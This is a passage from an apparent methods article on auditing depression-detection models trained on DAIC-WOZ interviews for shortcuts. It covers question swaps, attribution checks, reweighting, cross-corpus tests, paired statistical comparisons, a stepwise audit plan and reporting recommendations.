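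A model given only part of the input may score poorly even when the dataset contains a shortcut, because a cue may work only in combination with another part of the input. Suppose one person transcribes both sides of each depressed participant's interview, while two people transcribe one side each of every other interview. Half the transcribers write "okay" and half write "ok", and every pair happens to have one of each. The spellings on the two sides then match if the participant is depressed and differ otherwise. An interviewer-only model and a participant-only model would both do no better than chance with this cue, but a model given both sides could be right every time.

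Feng and colleagues built datasets with this property and then looked for milder cases in SNLI. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which means the classifier solved 15% of the examples it had missed. For example, given the word "camera", it correctly labelled the hypothesis that a boy was crying as a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, though it is arguably a sensible inference, since people tend to smile at cameras. A hypothesis-only test would miss the pattern in either case.

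A test may also fail to find a cue because the classifier is too weak. On the same SNLI hypotheses, Gururangan and colleagues' word-based classifier scored three points lower than Feng and colleagues' neural network. DAIC-WOZ has only 107 training interviews, so a failed test on it could mean that the model had too few examples to learn the cue.

### Swapping the questions and keeping the answers

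The most direct way to test whether a trained model uses a cue is to change only that cue and run the model again without retraining it. On DAIC-WOZ, a team could take a non-depressed participant's interview and replace Ellie's lines with those from a depressed participant's interview, leaving the answers unchanged. Because interviews differ in length, the team would have to match the questions by topic.

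Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that suits this test. Adapted to interviews, it is

s = P( f(A, Q_dep) = depressed | f(A, Q) = not depressed ),

where A stands for the participant's answers, Q for the original questions and Q_dep for the questions from a depressed participant's interview. It is the share of people whom the model had called "not depressed" but calls "depressed" after the swap. In their own experiments, on images, Adebayo and colleagues treated a score above 0.85 as showing that a model relied on the planted cue and a score below 0.1 as showing that it didn't.

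Spliced interviews may not make sense. For example, a participant might say they have never had a diagnosis, and Ellie then asks how long ago it was. The model might change its answer because the conversation is strange, whatever the questions are about. To help separate this effect from that of the questions' content, the team also gives the same participant the questions from a different non-depressed person's interview, which should disrupt the conversation about as much. If the model's answer changes to "depressed" for 12 of 30 people with questions from depressed interviews and for 3 of 30 with the control questions, the nine extra cases are evidence that the model uses the content of the questions.

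A smaller, less damaging edit would be to replace Ellie's follow-ups about diagnosis and therapy with "could you tell me more about that?", which is one of her fixed prompts and makes sense after almost any answer. A team could then check whether the model stops flagging depressed participants, although some of their answers would still reveal what she had originally asked.

Human readers should then check the edited conversations. Srikanth and Rudinger provide a good template. They took 600 examples from two inference datasets that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. One of them edited the context so that a different label became correct, without changing the sentence that contained the artifact. The other then labelled the edited examples without seeing the old or intended labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance),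 was 0.78 and 0.76 for the two datasets.

A neural network trained on the original data, which contained the artifacts, classified about 73% of the edited SNLI examples correctly. A word-based model with the same complete input got 16% right, so the network was evidently using the context. Srikanth and Rudinger say that the network's accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on the 50 examples they had changed from neutral to entailment, where the network may have depended more heavily on the artifact.

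If a swap changes nothing, the model may still use some other feature of Ellie's behavior, such as how often she speaks. A swap may also change the predicted probability without changing the label, so the team should report changes in both. To find out whether the model *needs* her questions, the team can shuffle Ellie's side among all the test interviews and recalculate the score. A fall to chance would mean that the model needs them, provided that control swaps have ruled out incoherence as the cause.

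None of the DAIC-WOZ studies described here has reported such a swap. Lin comes closest. It tested prompted models that each had to flag the same number of people, and giving them the whole dialogue instead of the participant's words alone changed a median of 17% of the decisions. Ellie's lines clearly affected the ratings, but the models could have used them either as useful context or as a shortcut.

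### Attribution by time and speaker

Researchers can run a swap test only if they already suspect a particular cue. Attribution methods are meant to identify such cues by scoring each word, pixel or moment of sound for its importance to a prediction. In an interview, researchers can add up these scores for each speaker and each tenth of the conversation to locate a model's evidence by speaker and time, as Watawana and colleagues recommend. The totals need a reference point, such as each speaker's share of the words. Ellie speaks about 23% of the words in an average DAIC-WOZ training interview, so she would receive about 23% of the importance if it were spread evenly over the words.

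There is good evidence that these methods can mislead. Clark and colleagues applied five of them to their cat and dog networks. All five highlighted the watermark, even for networks trained on photos without it or on photos where it was equally common for both animals. The methods responded mainly to how conspicuous the watermark was. Its presence in a test photo explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they assigned to that area, while its link to the label in training explained at most 3%.

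Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognize models that rely on shortcuts. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. When participants didn't know what shortcut to look for, the median rating for models that relied on one was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. When participants knew what shortcut to look for, only one method lowered the median to 2, and it works by testing for concepts that the user names in advance.

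Both experiments used images. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) studied text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planting simple word cues in training data and checking whether attribution methods found them. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods did poorly, while a method others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues about detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation method do this.

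Attribution may work better for whole parts of an input than for single words. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method that divides importance between an image and its accompanying text. A planted "Site:" line in the text raised the text's average share from 41% to 73%. With a strict threshold, the method flagged every planted image cue and 74% of the text cues, with no false alarms. The test groups were small, with 10 to 15 inputs each before filtering. The method also looks for departures from a model's usual balance, and there may be none in DAIC-WOZ because Ellie's follow-ups are part of the usual data.

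Before trusting a heatmap, a team can plant a cue in the training data, such as a harmless extra word in the transcripts of depressed participants, then retrain the model and check whether the heatmap highlights the cue. The team should also produce heatmaps for a model trained with shuffled labels. If these look like the real model's heatmaps, the heatmaps reveal little about what the real model learned.

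A map that spreads importance evenly across the words doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a cue such as interview length isn't located in any one word. A model may also not need the feature ranked most important. After Jouaiti and Ma equalized the volume of their dysarthria recordings, other features replaced loudness at the top of the ranking, and the score hardly changed.

### Matched and reweighted test data

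Matching discards people until the suspected cue is equally common among positive and negative cases, as in the COVID-19 study. Reweighting keeps everyone but counts some people more than others. A person with label y and cue value c receives the weight

w = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c),

which makes the label and the cue independent in the weighted data.

To illustrate the drawback, suppose Ellie asks 100 people about a past diagnosis and asks a follow-up question only of those who say yes. The follow-up question is the suspected cue.

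| | People | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, depressed | 28 | 0.49 |
| Follow-up, not depressed | 12 | 2.20 |
| No follow-up, depressed | 6 | 3.40 |
| No follow-up, not depressed | 54 | 0.73 |

After weighting, 34% of people are depressed in both groups, those who heard the follow-up and those who didn't. But the six depressed people who didn't hear it count as more than 20 people, so one prediction that is correct by chance among them has a large effect. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 61 people. Matching would leave 36.

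If a model's score stays high after reweighting, the chosen variables can't explain all of it. If the score drops sharply, the variables probably account for much of it, though the people given the most weight may also be harder to classify. Depressed people with no history of diagnosis could be one such group.

Calculating performance separately by group can also show whether a model works for some group despite a low average. Coppock and colleagues calculated the AUC within each of their matched groups and found it consistent with a low value of about 0.62 in every group.

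The typical error in matching is to overlook unmeasured confounders. Matching can also remove relevant evidence, as the dispute about COVID-19 symptoms shows. In DAIC-WOZ, Ellie's follow-ups depend on what the participant said, so removing their link to the label also removes some of the link between the participant's words and the label.

### Another corpus, site or protocol

Testing on a different dataset is the closest of these tests to actual use, but the result is the hardest to interpret. A model may do worse because a shortcut has disappeared, because the participants, labels, language or transcripts have changed, or because its cut-off doesn't fit the new data.

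When Lin moved from the original interviews to the 86 software-run sessions in E-DAIC, the share of participants flagged depended on how the cut-off was set. About 34% of the new participants were depressed. When Lin subtracted each model's average overrating in the original interviews from its new scores, the median share flagged was 23%. With cut-offs chosen to flag the right share of the original participants, it was 37%. These corrections can make a model appear to flag too few people or about the right number without changing the evidence it uses.

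Switching from manual to automatic transcripts changed a median of 5% of decisions, and 37% in the worst case. Running one of the models in a compressed format with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions.

A team can narrow down why performance drops on a new corpus by checking one possible cause at a time. It can transcribe the old interviews by the new method and test the model again. It can compare AUC with F1, because a poor cut-off lowers F1 but does not affect AUC. It can also train a fresh model on the new corpus. If that model also does badly on people in that corpus whom it was not trained on, the task may be harder there.

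A model that scores equally well on a second corpus may still rely on an artifact, because both corpora may contain it. E-DAIC, for example, consists mostly of DAIC-WOZ interviews.

### Comparing two models on the same interviews

Many of these tests end by comparing two scores from the same few people. McNemar's test uses only the people whom the two models classified differently. Of these, b are people whom only the first model classified correctly, and c are people whom only the second did. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c people is equally likely to fall in either group.

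*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* reports a macro F1 of 0.631 on 45 test interviews for both its text model and its timing model, and 0.669 for the two combined. Compared with text alone, the combined model corrected 10 errors and introduced 8. Two equally good models would differ by a split at least that uneven 81% of the time. Compared with timing alone, the combined model corrected two errors and introduced none. If the models were equally good, two changes would both go in the same direction half the time.

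A difference in accuracy between two models can be significant at the 5% level only if at least six people are classified correctly by just one of the models. If there are exactly six, the same model must be correct on all of them, which is a difference of 17 percentage points on the 35 development interviews.

A paired bootstrap makes it easier to find the margin of error for macro F1, which isn't a simple count of correct answers. The team randomly draws 35 people from the 35, with repeats allowed, and calculates both models' scores on that sample. It does this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the differences between the two scores. If that range includes zero, the data don't show which model is better.

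The number of interviews needed for a reliable comparison is approximately

n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²))² / δ²,

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and d is the share of people whom only one of the models gets right. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

Burdisso and colleagues' scores of 0.85 and 0.88 correspond to five and four errors in 35 interviews, so δ = 1/35, or about 0.03. For seven of the 35 people, only one of the two networks was correct, so d = 0.2. With these values, the formula gives about 1,900 interviews. If the networks disagreed half as often, it would give about 960. Even if the better network correctly classified everyone the other did, the comparison would still need about 270 interviews, more than the 189 in all of DAIC-WOZ.

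These figures account only for chance in who was interviewed, but results also vary between training runs. Sha and colleagues trained a simple classifier with 50 random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. A team should therefore train each model several times before comparing them.

### An audit plan for a new DAIC-WOZ model

Suppose a team has built a text model that takes both speakers' words as input, and wants to claim that the model detects depression from what participants say. The plan below starts with the checks that take the least effort and uses the test split only near the end. Steps 3 to 7 use cross-validation on the 142 training and development interviews, so every prediction is for someone the model hasn't trained on.

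1. **Write down the claim and the analysis.** The team names the intended evidence, the main metric and the stopping rules before training, as Coppock and colleagues did for their analysis. *Stop* if the real aim is to read whole consultations, since the interviewer's questions would then be legitimate evidence and the team would need a different plan.
2. **Check the data.** The team corrects participant 409's label and repairs or excludes sessions with known faults. It also reads a sample of transcripts to check that each line belongs to the right speaker. *Stop* if any participant appears in more than one split.
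3. **Run the baselines.** These are a constant answer, a coin toss, and small models based on gender, session number and interview length. *Stop* if the paired bootstrap interval for the new model's lead over the best of them includes zero.
4. **Train on parts of the input.** The team trains the same design on Ellie's words, the participant's words, both together, and the timing of turns alone. Each version gets the same number of trial settings and several seeds. *Stop* if the version with both speakers doesn't clearly beat the interviewer-only version, because the score then gives no support to a claim about participants' language.
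5. **Swap the questions.** The team compares questions from depressed participants' interviews with control questions from non-depressed ones. *Stop* if significantly more people become "depressed" with the former. The simplest repair is to remove Ellie's lines, retrain and return to step 3. For the new participant-only model, the matching experiment is to mask what participants say about past diagnoses and treatment.
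6. **Look for other cues.** The team maps importance by speaker and time, after checking that the method can find a planted word. A suspicious region is a reason for another swap, and the audit *stops* only if that swap changes the predictions.
7. **Reweight the data.** The team balances gender, then separately balances whether participants mention a past diagnosis. *Stop* if the 95% interval for the AUC includes 0.5. A failure on gender alone would undermine the whole claim. A failure on past diagnosis would mean that the team has no evidence that the model can find unrecognized depression.
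8. **Use the test split once.** The model, its settings and its cut-off are now final. *Stop* if it fails to beat the baselines on these 47 people, and report the result without further tuning.
9. **Test elsewhere.** The team starts with the 86 software-run E-DAIC sessions, transcribed in the same way as the training interviews, and then tries a corpus with a different interview protocol. *Stop* if the AUC is close to 0.5, and limit the claim to DAIC-WOZ. If only F1 has fallen, the team can reset the cut-off with some local labels and score the remaining people. In Lin's study, 40 labelled participants were enough to raise accuracy from about 60% to 75%.

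Many models would fail at step 3 or 4 simply because 142 interviews are too few to show a clear lead. Such a failure doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, but the team still lacks enough evidence for its claim.

### What a paper should report

Two recent guidelines cover much of the general reporting. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) includes studies that only write prompts for a model or evaluate one, so it applies to a model that rates depression without being trained for the task. Of its 19 main items and 50 subitems, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that compare an AI system's answers with a reference diagnosis. It has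 40 items, 14 of them new for AI, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it.

The STARD-AI checklist asks for the test's intended use and its place in the clinical workflow. On DAIC-WOZ, this determines whether Ellie's questions count as evidence. But a reporting guideline can't make researchers run an interviewer-only model or a question swap, and a carefully reported study can still rest on a shortcut. A paper on clinical interviews should therefore also include:

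- the intended evidence, and exactly which speakers' words or sounds the model received;
- the release of the corpus, the corrected labels and the excluded sessions;
- the baseline and partial-input scores, with the same tuning effort as for the main model;
- the number of settings and seeds tried, and which split the team used to choose among them;
- the number of errors in each class, with a paired interval for every claimed improvement;
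- the result of any swap, including the control swap and the human check for coherence.

Of the 66 DAIC-WOZ papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed, 28 used the interviewer's turns and another 17 didn't make clear whether they had. Eight didn't specify which part of the data their results came from, and only 10 had public code.

Authors could also publish each model's prediction for every participant, listed by participant number, if the corpus license permits. Other teams with access to the labels could then run paired tests without rebuilding the model or estimating its results from rounded F1 scores.
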